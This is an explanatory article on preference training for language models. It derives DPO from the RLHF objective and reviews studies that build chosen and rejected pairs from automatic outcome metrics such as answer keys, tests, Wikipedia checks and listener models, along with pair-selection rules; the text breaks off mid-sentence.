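# Preference pairs from measured task outcomes: how outcome-ranked DPO differs from RLHF

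## Who ranks the answers, and how the ranking trains the model

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. The model produces an answer by drawing one token after another, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over answers y to a prompt x, which is called a *policy* and written π(y|x).

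Developers first train the model to predict huge amounts of text, most of it from the web. After this, it has a lot of knowledge but may not answer the questions it is given. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives the question "What is the capital of France?" and continues with a question about the capital of Germany. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to make the model useful.

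Much of post-training works by comparing answers. A *preference pair* is two answers to the same prompt, one marked as better (the *chosen* answer) and the other as worse (the *rejected* one). People can mark the answers, or an automatic procedure can measure how well each one did its task, for instance whether a sum came out right or a program passed its tests. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on such pairs, and *outcome-ranked DPO* is DPO on pairs ranked by an automatic measurement. Outcome-ranked DPO is usually compared with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method behind ChatGPT. DPO's mathematics grows out of RLHF's, so RLHF has to be explained first.

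### RLHF in three steps

The standard example of RLHF is InstructGPT, a model from OpenAI. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that hired labellers had written for about 13,000 prompts. This gave them a model with a basic ability to follow instructions, which they then trained further using the three steps of RLHF.

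First, a team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so ranking nine answers produces 36 preference pairs.

The second step fits a *reward model*, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r(x,y). The labellers never supplied such numbers, only orderings, so something has to connect the two. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends on the difference between their rewards:

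P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 in reward gives the better answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Only the difference in reward matters, so adding ten points to the reward of every answer to a given prompt changes no prediction. The derivation of DPO relies on this fact. Training then adjusts the network to make the labellers' actual orderings as probable as possible by minimising −log σ( r(x,y_c) − r(x,y_r) ) over all the pairs, where y_c is the chosen answer and y_r is the rejected one.

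InstructGPT's largest policy had 175 billion parameters, but its reward model had only 6 billion because the team had found that training reward models of the larger size could be unstable. The team also trained reward models on rankings from four fifths of the labellers and tested them on rankings from the rest. These models predicted the held-out labellers' choices about 70% of the time, which is close to how often the labellers agreed with each other (about 73%).

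In the third step, reinforcement learning, the policy generates answers to another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifts the policy towards answers that score well. This step uses no human labels. Reinforcement learning is necessary because text consists of discrete tokens, so gradients can't be computed from the score back through the sampled words to the network's weights.

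Left to itself, this loop would drive the policy towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate. A reward model is accurate only near the sort of answers it learned from. The objective therefore includes a charge for moving away from the *reference model* π_ref, a frozen copy of the model from which training started:

maximise E[ r(x,y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own answers. The second, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over those same answers. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to answers that are unlikely under the reference model. The constant β sets the weight of the divergence relative to the reward, so a smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference model to increase reward.

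Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Ouyang and colleagues claimed only that the model now matched the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their labellers and researchers. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), RLHF must hold four models in memory at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value model, which estimates how much reward to expect and so steadies the updates. DPO needs only the policy and the reference model.

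### From the same objective to DPO

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows how to train on preference pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The method uses algebra based on the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution on paper. Lambert goes through the algebra line by line in *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training. In outline, it takes four steps.

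Begin with the objective itself. Both of its terms are averages over the policy's answers, so they fit under one average:

maximise E[ r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

Next, find the policy that maximises it. Dividing by β and flipping the sign turns the problem into a minimisation:

minimise E[ log( π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) ) ) ]

This is almost a KL divergence between π and the expression under it. The one obstacle is that the expression does not add up to 1 over all possible answers, as a probability distribution must. Dividing it by its own sum, Z(x), repairs that and changes the objective only by a constant over which the policy has no influence. A KL divergence is never negative, and it reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide. So the best policy is simply the repaired expression:

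π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. Suppose the reference model solves a problem 20% of the time, and a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. With β = 1 the optimal policy is right about 40% of the time, with β = 0.5 about 65%, and with β = 0.1 more than 99.9%. The formula can't be used directly, because nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model. It is a sum over every text the model could write.

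The third step gets around this by reading the formula backwards. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log( π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

A policy that is optimal for some reward determines that reward up to a term that depends only on the prompt. The part it determines, β times the log of the probability ratio, is the *implicit reward*. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward function has a counterpart of this form that predicts the same preferences and has the same optimal policy.

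Finally, put this expression into the Bradley-Terry model. That model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and both contain the same β log Z(x), so the term that nobody could compute cancels. What remains is the probability of an ordering, written purely in terms of the policy and the reference model. One then trains the policy π to make the recorded orderings as probable as possible, exactly as one would have trained the reward model:

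loss = −log σ( β log( π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x) ) − β log( π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x) ) )

The DPO loss is RLHF's reward-model loss with the implicit reward in place of the network's output. Ordinary gradient descent can minimise it, and in basic DPO the policy generates no text during training because all the pairs are collected beforehand. DPO combines the second and third of RLHF's three steps into one.

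DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy, assuming that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that there are enough pairs to determine the reward. With a finite set of pairs, the two methods can produce different policies, and experiments are needed to determine which is better.

### The loss at work on one pair

The implicit reward of an answer measures how much more probable training has made it than it was at the start. The loss falls when the chosen answer gains ground on the rejected one in that sense, whichever of the two was likelier to begin with. Its gradient makes the mechanism plainer. With r̂ for the implicit reward, one pair contributes

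−β · σ( r̂(x,y_r) − r̂(x,y_c) ) · ( ∇ log π(y_c|x) − ∇ log π(y_r|x) )

A step against this gradient raises the chosen answer's probability and lowers the rejected answer's. The factor σ(…) is a weight between 0 and 1. It is large when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly and shrinks towards zero once the ranking is right by a wide margin, so training focuses on the pairs that the policy still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weight could make the model degenerate.

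Lambert uses the prompt "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?", to which the answer is 77. Suppose the model produces two answers, one that ends in 77 and one that forgets the prime number 2 and ends in 75. Comparing them with an answer key makes the first the chosen answer and the second the rejected one. Suppose also that the reference model gives the right answer a log-probability of −42 and the wrong one −40, so the wrong answer is about seven times as likely as the right one. Let β be 0.1.

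| State of the policy | Log-probability, chosen | Log-probability, rejected | Implicit reward, chosen | Implicit reward, rejected | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | −42 | −40 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Moved the right way | −39 | −45 | +0.3 | −0.5 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Moved the wrong way | −47 | −37 | −0.5 | +0.3 | 1.17 | 0.69 |

At the start the policy and the reference model are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is log 2 for every pair. In the second row, the right answer has become about 20 times as probable as it was at the start (e³) and the wrong one about 1/150 as probable (e⁻⁵). The implicit rewards now differ by 0.8, and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so the loss has dropped to 0.37 and the pair pulls less strongly on the policy. If other pairs had moved the policy in the opposite direction, as in the third row, this pair would pull more than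 twice as strongly as in the second. The loss depends only on the gap between the implicit rewards, so log-probabilities of −47 and −53 would also give 0.37, even though the right answer would be less likely than at the start. This failure is known as likelihood displacement.

### Two choices, four combinations

An answer key ranked that pair. A labeller who recognised 77 as correct would have produced the same pair, and so the same loss and gradient, because the formula has no term for the source of the ranking. Lambert says in his lecture that these algorithms need feedback data, "not necessarily human feedback data".

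The original DPO experiments used both human and automatic rankings. For summaries of Reddit posts and for dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues used comparisons that people had made. For a third task, in which a model had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, a sentiment classifier rated the continuations, and the one it rated more likely to be positive became the chosen answer. A classifier's rating is less definitive than a check against an answer key, but the training method was the same whether people or software ranked the pairs.

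Reinforcement learning also works with labels from any source, as long as each answer gets a number. That number can come from a reward model, but it can also come from a *verifier*, a program that accepts or rejects an answer. For the prime-number prompt, the verifier extracts the final figure, compares it with 77 and returns 1 or 0. For code, it runs a set of tests. Lambert and his collaborators named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in 2024, in their work on an open model called Tülu 3, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 then made it famous.

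So there are two decisions to make, one about who or what judges the answers and one about how the judgements change the model. Together they give four combinations:

| | Reinforcement learning | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| **People compare the answers** | RLHF: a reward model learns from the comparisons, then scores new answers | DPO as first proposed: the comparisons train the policy directly |
| **An automatic measurement scores the answers** | RLVR: a verifier scores new answers | Outcome-ranked DPO: the scores sort answers into pairs, which train the policy directly |

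Many methods fall between these rows. According to Lambert, most popular datasets for DPO now consist of pairs in which a strong language model (an *LLM judge*) has judged which answer is better. The judging is automatic, but it doesn't measure whether either answer succeeded. Using a reward model to sort answers into pairs for DPO is closer to the top row, since the reward model was trained on human preferences.

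Outcome-ranked DPO and RLHF sit diagonally opposite each other in this table, so switching from one to the other changes both the labels and the loss. If a team makes that switch and its model gets better at mathematics, the improvement may be real, but the comparison can't show whether it came from the labels, the loss, or something else that changed along the way. For example, Lambert lists several developers of reasoning models who dropped the KL penalty altogether when they used verifiers instead of reward models and trained for much longer.

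Only a comparison within one row isolates the effect of the training method. Rafailov and colleagues made one in the top row, using DPO and PPO to train the same starting model on the same human comparisons of summaries. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time and PPO's did 57% of the time. Later work has mostly found that reinforcement learning does better. Lambert reviewed several studies, some of which used the same data for both methods, and puts DPO "a hair behind" reinforcement learning.

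Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), whose paper *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* is in the bottom row, kept the verifier fixed and varied the training. Their starting model solved 47.4% of the competition mathematics problems in Math500. DPO raised this to 53.7% when the answers were sampled once before training, and to 58.7% when they were sampled afresh at every step. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, reached a similar 58.1%. When the answers were sampled therefore mattered far more than which of the two losses was used. Someone who compared only DPO on presampled answers with online reinforcement learning would have wrongly attributed the gap to the loss.

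Isolating the effect of the labels requires two runs with the same model, loss, prompts and sampled answers, where people rank the answers for one run and a measurement ranks them for the other. Lanchantin and colleagues report two online DPO runs that share a starting model but differ in both prompts and labels. The run on mathematics problems with a verifier gave the 58.7% above. The run on everyday user requests with a reward model gave 35.0%, well below the starting model's score. This gap doesn't show that measured outcomes make better labels than learned preferences, because a model trained only on everyday requests may get worse at mathematics however its answers are ranked.

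That confound is hard to avoid, because the tasks people judge tend to differ from the tasks scored by measurement. Ouyang and colleagues sorted the prompts that OpenAI's customers sent and found that about 57% were for open-ended writing or brainstorming. About 18% were for classification or question answering, which automatic metrics can score most easily.

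## What counts as a measured outcome

How many tasks a metric can score depends on how broadly one defines "metric". An answer key for arithmetic clearly qualifies. But researchers also rank outputs automatically using a neural network's prediction of how good a recording sounds, or one language model's rating of another's essay. The DPO loss has the same form for all of these rankings, so one has to look at where each score comes from to tell them apart.

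### A definition and three questions

An *outcome metric* is an automatic procedure that scores an answer by how well it did at a task, without asking a person which answer is better. It is a function m(x, y, z), where x is the prompt, y is the answer and z is information outside the answer that determines how well it did, such as a known solution, a set of tests or the result of an election. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) formalizes the simplest case, in which every problem x has a known answer a and the reward depends on whether the model's response agrees with a.

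A reward model has no z, because its score r(x,y) only predicts what people would prefer. An LLM judge usually has no z either. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) sampled four answers to each prompt, had Gemini 3.5 Flash score them, and built DPO pairs from the scores. The pairs used no human preference labels, but they still aren't outcome-ranked. A judge that receives a reference answer and decides only whether a response matches it is much closer to a verifier, because the reference answer supplies z.

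Some automatic labels are assigned without reading the answers. In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) describe datasets in which the answer from the stronger of two models is always the chosen one. They trained two Llama models on the same pairs of answers, once with this fixed rule and once with a reward model's labels. The reward model's labels gave better results in seven of eight comparisons on chat benchmarks. On one benchmark, Llama 2's win rate rose from 8.9% to 10.6% with the reward model's labels and fell to 6.7% with the fixed rule.

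Three questions help to place any automatic score:

1. Does the score depend on the task having succeeded?
2. Does a learned model stand anywhere in the measuring chain?
3. Where did people enter?

We can answer question 1 by changing a response just enough to make it fail. If the response to the prime-number problem ends in 75 instead of 77, the verifier's score drops from 1 to 0. A reward model might give both versions nearly the same score, since they differ by only one digit.

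A signal must be more than deterministic to count as a measured outcome. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, defines a verifiable reward as a deterministic signal that a program can check, and one of its examples is an image whose CLIP similarity exceeds a threshold. CLIP is a neural network that scores how well an image fits a caption. It gives the same score every time for the same image and caption, but that score may have little to do with what the developer wants. When *DeDPO* (2026) compared automatic labels for pairs of images with human preferences, CLIP agreed with people about 50% of the time, no better than chance. A vision-language model acting as a judge agreed with them about 80% of the time, so it is the better labeller if the aim is to make images people like.

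Question 2 matters because a learned model's errors become errors in the labels, which training can exploit. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to post-training, says a test suite "can't be flattered the way a learned scorer can". Some metrics are in effect reward models. *Aligning Generative Speech Enhancement with Perceptual Feedback* (2025) ranks cleaned-up recordings for DPO by UTMOS, a network that predicts the marks human listeners would give. Nobody listens to the recordings to rank them, but the score is still an estimate of human opinion.

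### From hard to soft

The table orders the main kinds of metric from hard to soft. A hard metric leaves little room between scoring well and succeeding.

| Kind of metric | What settles the score | Learned model in the chain | Human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a known answer | The reference solution | Usually none | Writing problems and solutions |
| Running tests | What the program does when it runs | None | Writing the tests |
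| A resolved real-world event | What happened | None, if the rule is clear | Writing the question and the rule for resolving it |
| Performance of a second system | How well that system does with the output | Often the second system itself | Marking what the second system should find or answer |
| A computed proxy for quality | A feature that usually accompanies success | Often | Choosing the proxy, and sometimes rating its training data |

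*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal proofs, factual questions that can be checked against a database, and games with a winner as domains where a program can check correctness. Even in these domains, the check covers only part of the task. If a math solution is graded against an answer key, only the final answer counts, so a model that reaches the correct answer of 77 through two errors that cancel gets full marks. Similarly, tests of code cover only the inputs that somebody thought to include.

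Real-world events can be used to score forecasts on questions whose answers nobody knows yet, such as whether a central bank will raise interest rates by June. Chance affects these scores, since a sensible forecast can still turn out wrong.

Scoring an answer through a second system makes sense when the answer is only a means to something else. For example, a search engine given a short query may miss relevant documents that use different words. A language model can help by writing a passage that answers the query, which gives the search engine more to match. *Retrieval-Feedback-Driven Distillation and Preference Alignment for Efficient LLM-based Query Expansion* (Li and Zhou, 2026) ranks such passages by how much they change nDCG@10. This measure of search quality counts the relevant documents in the first ten results, with more weight for those that appear higher. The search engine stayed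 fixed, so any difference in score came from the passage. A 4-billion-parameter model that first learned to imitate a 685-billion-parameter teacher and then trained with DPO reached about 97% of the teacher's search quality on one benchmark. *Montessori-Instruct* (2024) similarly ranks the training examples that a teacher model writes by whether they help or harm a student model.

Such a metric requires knowing what the second system should have produced. For search, that means knowing which documents are relevant, and marking them takes a lot of work. *References Indeed Matter?* (2025) uses automatically obtained reference passages instead of marked documents. *Evaluating the Utility of Grounding Documents with Reference-Free LLM-based Metrics* (Hua, Castellucci and colleagues, 2026) uses no references. Its second system is a language model that answers questions from retrieved documents,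 and the paper ranks rewritten search queries by how confident that model is in its answer.

Hua and colleagues also tested how closely confidence tracks success. They took questions that a model answered correctly from one set of documents and incorrectly from another, and predicted that the set with the higher confidence would be the one that led to the correct answer. The prediction was correct 66% of the time for one model and 69% for another. Predictions based on the search engine's relevance scores were correct less than a quarter of the time. DPO on confidence-ranked queries still improved the accuracy of the final answers by up to 9.4 percentage points, so confidence can be worth training on even though it is a rather noisy proxy for success. *Relevance to Utility* (2025) works at a similar point in the pipeline but builds its pairs from the outcome itself, which is whether the answering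 model gets the question right.

### True statements and faithful summaries

A biography can contain a dozen true statements and five false ones, so there is no single correct answer to compare it with. Checking biographies by hand is slow, and Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, cite a cost of about $2,000 for 505 of them. They instead used two automatic methods to score and rank answers. Their data included ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people and six answers to each of 900 medical questions. They made a preference pair from any two answers to the same prompt that had different scores.

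One score measures agreement with Wikipedia. GPT-3.5 splits the response into single claims, a smaller language model checks each claim against the relevant article, and the score is the share of claims the article supports. The other score measures how consistently a Llama model answers questions about the claims, without using a reference text. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and the Llama model answers it 20 times. Each claim's score is the share of the 20 answers that match the most common one, and the response's score is the average over its claims.

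The results for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters were as follows, with claims counted per answer:

| Training | Biographies: true / false claims | Share true | Medical answers: true / false claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 12.2 / 5.2 | 70.1% | 11.8 / 6.8 | 63.5% |
| Llama 2's own RLHF version | 19.0 / 6.4 | 74.8% | 9.6 / 5.5 | 63.6% |
| DPO, ranked by Wikipedia | 17.1 / 2.0 | 89.5% | 12.5 / 3.5 | 78.3% |
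| DPO, ranked by confidence | 11.3 / 2.1 | 84.6% | 11.4 / 4.8 | 70.4% |

Compared with imitation, training on the Wikipedia ranking led to more true claims and fewer false ones. Training on the confidence ranking mostly removed false claims, but on medical questions Llama 1 made slightly more of them after this training than before. The RLHF row doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because that model is a general chatbot trained on other prompts.

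The evaluation in the table is also circular, because it counts claims with the same Wikipedia score used to rank the training pairs. Tian and colleagues therefore paid people to check answers from Llama 1 against Wikipedia. These checkers found that the share of true statements rose from 58% to 85% in biographies and from 66% to 84% in medical answers. The improvement was real, although the automatic score had overestimated the accuracy of the biographies and underestimated that of the medical answers.

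The Wikipedia score depends on the claims being true, at least where Wikipedia covers the subject correctly. It is a measured outcome, although computing it takes two learned models. The confidence score measures consistency rather than truth, so a model that makes the same mistake 20 times gets the maximum score. The most common reply doesn't even have to match the claim in the biography. The method works to the extent that models tend to answer consistently when they are right.

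Summaries are harder still, because they can only be checked against the original text, and every practical way of doing that is unreliable. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) combines two weak metrics. One compares the meaning of the summary's sentences with the meaning of the source's, and the other uses a network trained to tell whether one text follows from another. For each document, a model writes two summaries with similar wording, so that they differ in facts more than in style. The pair goes into the training data only if both metrics score the same summary higher. This rule discarded between 27% and 37% of pairs.

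Ye and colleagues measured the result with AlignScore, a third automatic metric of factual consistency. On news articles, BART, an older summarisation model, improved from 61.9 to 86.6, and Llama 3.2 improved from 86.1 to 88.7. The labelling method made a great difference. A rival method always labels as preferred the summary that comes from a more thorough search over possible wordings. When BART trained on one type of similar pair, it scored 36.3 with that method's labels and 86.1 with labels from the two metrics. Dropping the disputed pairs helped less consistently, raising the score in 11 of 16 settings and lowering it in five.

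However, when ChatGPT compared summaries of Reddit posts for overall quality, those from metric-ranked DPO won only 39% to 43% of the time against those from RLHF. The preferred summaries contained more detail, while the metric-trained models left details out and so had less to get wrong. RLHF, which trained on general human preferences, had lowered AlignScore for all three models tested. Both metrics measure a property that good summaries usually have, but a model can raise its scores partly by writing less. No people rated the summaries, so the size of the trade-off is uncertain.

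### Explanations that nobody can mark

Explanations are an even harder case because a reader can tell whether a language model's explanation of its answer sounds plausible, but not whether it reflects what drove the answer.

Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, tried to measure this with *attribution*, a family of methods that estimate how much each word of the prompt contributed to an output. Their model answers a multiple-choice question and then writes five explanations. For each explanation, they compute the Spearman correlation between the prompt words' contributions to the explanation and their contributions to the answer. The correlation is 1 when both rank the words in the same order and around 0 when the two orders are unrelated. They use the explanation with the highest correlation as the chosen one and the one with the lowest as the rejected one.

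On one set of commonsense questions, DPO raised the average correlation for Llama 3.1 from 0.18 to 0.21. Training the model to imitate only the chosen explanations lowered it to 0.11, so the gain depended on the contrast with the rejected ones. Accuracy on the questions barely changed, and the correlation was almost unrelated to whether the model's answer was right.

It is less clear what the score does measure. Training with one attribution method mostly failed to improve the correlation under another. Admoni and colleagues had two such methods rank the same five explanations for each of more than 10,000 questions, and the methods agreed on the best one about 20% of the time. The researchers call the overall agreement moderate, but picking the best explanation at random would also give 20%. Because the methods agree on the best explanation about as often as chance, a higher score under one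 of them is weak evidence that an explanation has become more faithful. The score is a computed proxy, and human raters can't check it because they have no access to the model's internal signals.

In *Aligning Explanations with Human Communication*, Teneggi, Wang and colleagues (2025) test explanations on a task that can succeed or fail. An image classifier predicts a bird's species from a photograph. A "speaker" model describes the bird in a few short claims, and a "listener" model guesses the classifier's prediction from those claims alone. The score for ranking descriptions adds together how many claims are accurate and how well the listener does.

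In a control that left the listener out of the score and rewarded only accurate claims, listeners recovered the classifier's prediction 13% of the time on 200 bird species, compared with 53% when training also rewarded the listener's success. On chest X-rays the figure rose from 85% to 99%. The metric measures a real but limited outcome, because the listener is a neural network trained alongside the speaker, and it succeeds by recovering the classifier's prediction even if that prediction is wrong. To test whether people also benefit, Teneggi and colleagues asked 40 participants to identify birds from the descriptions. Participants did better with descriptions from a speaker trained for a listener, but the study used only five species, and the researchers favoured ones on which the simulated listeners had done well.

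*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to explain why a reward model scored two answers differently. Each explanation names a behaviour behind the difference, for instance that one answer breaks a solution into steps. To test it, another language model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The explanation passes if the lower score rises and the higher score falls. Explanations that pass become the chosen examples, and an equal number that fail become the rejected ones.

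DPO improved the pass rate for all nine combinations of explainer and reward model. In one combination, it rose from 32% to 48%, compared with 36% for GPT-4o without special training, so about half of the explanations still failed. The test can rely on the reward model because the explanations are about that model's behaviour, including its biases. The weakness is the model that rewrites the answers. If it makes an answer longer while adding numbered steps, the score may rise because of the length, and a false explanation would then pass. Apart from this problem, the test measures whether an explanation is correct, which a correlation between attributions cannot do.

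Whether such a test is possible can depend on the form of the answer. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning, not DPO, to train models to describe their own behaviour accurately. In one experiment, the model simulates flips of a biased coin and separately states the coin's chance of landing heads. This experiment has an outcome metric, because a formula can score the stated chance exactly by calculating how probable the flips would be if it were correct. Another experiment has the same aim, but the model states in words how it handles requests for, say, hate speech. No formula can decide whether a reply follows such a rule, so a jury of language models judges this instead, and the experiment has no outcome metric.

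### Where people enter

The pairs in these studies come "without human labels" in the sense that nobody compared two answers, but most of them still depend on human work. People wrote the Wikipedia articles behind Tian and colleagues' ranking. The measured accuracy of a bird description depends on annotations that people made for 312 possible claims about a bird's colour, shape and markings. *TUR-DPO* (2026) ranks answers to mathematics and factual questions with an LLM judge and a few small verifiers, and it calibrates the judge with two human labels for each of 200 examples per domain. Even a metric that needs no annotations, such as the correlation between attributions, reflects somebody's decision about what a good answer is.

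Some tasks don't need a person to supply the standard, but they tend to be artificial. In the coin experiment, a program can generate any number of coins with known biases. Most useful tasks have no such program, so somebody has to supply the standard. "Without human labels" therefore means without human comparisons of answers, but seldom without human work. The main differences are when people do the work and how many answers it covers. A labeller's comparison covers two answers, while an answer key written once can be used to score every answer the model gives to that problem, though any mistakes in the key will carry over into the scores.

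## From scored samples to chosen and rejected answers

An outcome metric gives every answer a score, but the DPO loss needs pairs of answers. Someone therefore has to decide how many answers to sample, which ones to pair and which pairs to leave out. Even with a flawless metric, these decisions affect which problems the model trains on and which mistakes it learns to avoid.

### The procedure

Given a set of prompts and a metric, the usual procedure has six steps:

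1. Sample n answers to each prompt from the current model, with enough randomness (a high enough *temperature*) that the answers differ.
2. Score every answer with the metric.
3. Split the answers into passes and fails, or rank them if the metric is graded.
4. Form pairs within each prompt, with the higher-scoring answer as the chosen one.
5. Filter out ties, duplicates, broken answers and pairs of very different lengths.
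6. Train on the remaining pairs with the DPO loss, using the starting model as the reference model.

*Q-Reflector* (2026) follows these steps closely. Its model judges an action on a computer from screenshots taken before and after it. The procedure samples five answers per input at a temperature of 0.8 and sorts them only by whether the final verdict matches an audited label, as with an answer key in mathematics. It removes duplicates, truncated answers and answers in the wrong format, then pairs a right answer with up to two wrong ones.

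### Eight programs and three pairing rules

Step 4 leaves the most room for choice. Suppose a prompt asks for a function that adds up the primes below a given number, and ten tests check the result. The model writes eight programs:

| Program | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Eight answers form 28 pairs, 24 of which have different scores. If a program must pass all ten tests to count as a pass, three common rules give very different training data:

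| Rule | Pairs from this prompt | What the rule discards |
|---|---|---|
| A random pass with a random fail | 1, drawn from 15 candidates | All differences among the failing programs |
| Best with worst | 1: A, B or C over H | Everything in between, including the near miss D |
| All pairs at least three tests apart | 20 | Four ties and four close pairs, including A, B and C over D |

Pairing a random passing sample with a random failing one treats D, which fails only one test, the same as H. D is the rejected answer in one draw out of five, and the resulting pair contrasts a correct program with an almost correct one.

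Pairing the best program with the worst always makes H the rejected answer. If H crashes on its first line, the pair mostly teaches the model not to crash, even though only one of its eight programs crashed.

The minimum margin makes the most use of the eight programs, but in eight of its 20 pairs the chosen program fails at least one test. One pair ranks F above H, so training favours a program that fails six of the ten tests. The prompt also counts 20 times as much as a prompt that supplies a single pair, unless the developer sets a cap. The DPO loss does not use the scores, so a pair with scores of 10 and 0 starts with the same weight as one with 7 and 4.

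The studies above and similar ones have used all three rules. Tian and colleagues paired any two answers with different scores, which is a minimum margin of almost zero, and Admoni and colleagues paired the best explanation with the worst. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) pairs a passing program with a failing one for its DPO runs. *OffSeeker* (2026), which trains agents to research questions online, uses an LLM evaluator to score several attempts at each task. *OffSeeker* then pairs each of the top two attempts with each of the bottom two and drops pairs with equal scores, leaving about 21,000 pairs.

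With a pass/fail metric, most of these differences disappear. A, B and C score 1 and the other five score 0, so pairing the best with the worst means pairing a random pass with a random fail. Requiring a minimum margin gives all 15 pass-fail pairs, and the only remaining decision is how many of them to keep.

### Prompts that give no pair

If all n answers pass, or all of them fail, there is nothing to pair. Suppose the model solves a problem with probability p and the samples are independent. All n answers pass with probability pⁿ and all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of getting a usable pair is

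P(usable pair) = 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

With eight samples and p = 0.5, the probability that a problem gives a pair is about 0.99. With p = 0.05, it is about 0.34, because there is a 66% chance that all eight answers fail. The formula is symmetric in p and 1 − p, so a problem that the model solves 95% of the time also gives a pair only about a third of the time.

| Success rate p | n = 4 | n = 8 | n = 32 |
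|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.81 |
| 0.20 or 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.83 | over 0.99 |
| 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.99 | over 0.99 |

The training data therefore tilts, unintentionally, towards problems of middling difficulty. In a prompt set split equally between problems with p = 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95, the middling third supplies 60% of the pairs if the developer draws eight samples per prompt and keeps one pair from each usable prompt. Its share rises to 72% if the developer keeps every combination of a pass and a fail. The expected number of such pairs per problem is n(n − 1)p(1 − p), which is 14 for a middling problem and fewer than three for each of the others.

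Losing the easy problems does little harm because the model already solves them, but losing the hard ones matters more. Sampling 32 answers instead of eight recovers many of the hard problems and lowers the middle third's share to 38%, but the added pairs are less reliable. If the verifier accepts 1% of wrong answers, about 1% of passing answers are wrong on problems the model solves half the time, compared with about half on problems it solves 1% of the time.

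Real yields can be low. *Q-Reflector* got 559 pairs from 880 inputs. One input could supply two pairs, so at least 321 inputs supplied none. Some of these had unresolved labels or answers that failed the format checks, so the formula accounts for only part of the shortfall.

In *LLM-jp-4*, a report on a family of Japanese models, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) sampled four answers per prompt at three levels of reasoning effort and had an LLM judge score them. For the smaller model, one set of Japanese mathematics problems gave 2,251 usable pairs at low effort, 1,200 at medium effort and 478 at high effort. A similar pattern may explain these counts. A model that reasons for longer plausibly gets more of these problems right every time, so the judge finds no difference in quality between the answers.

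Developers can recover some of the lost prompts in two ways. One is to use KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single answers marked good or bad, so it can use a problem on which every sample failed. The other is to resample during training, since a problem that was too hard for the starting model may be only moderately hard for a later one.

### Ties and near-ties

Most developers drop ties. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, tested keeping near-ties. For Chinese-to-English translation, their model generated 32 translations of each sentence, and BLEURT, a neural network that compares a translation with a human reference, scored them. The highest- and lowest-scoring translations formed a clear pair. The two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair, and the slightly higher-scoring one was the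 chosen answer. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind.

Adding the tied pairs made the translations worse at nearly every distance from the reference model. It also kept the policy closer to that model. The reason is visible in the policy that DPO would reach with perfect data. If γ is the true probability that y₁ beats y₂, then

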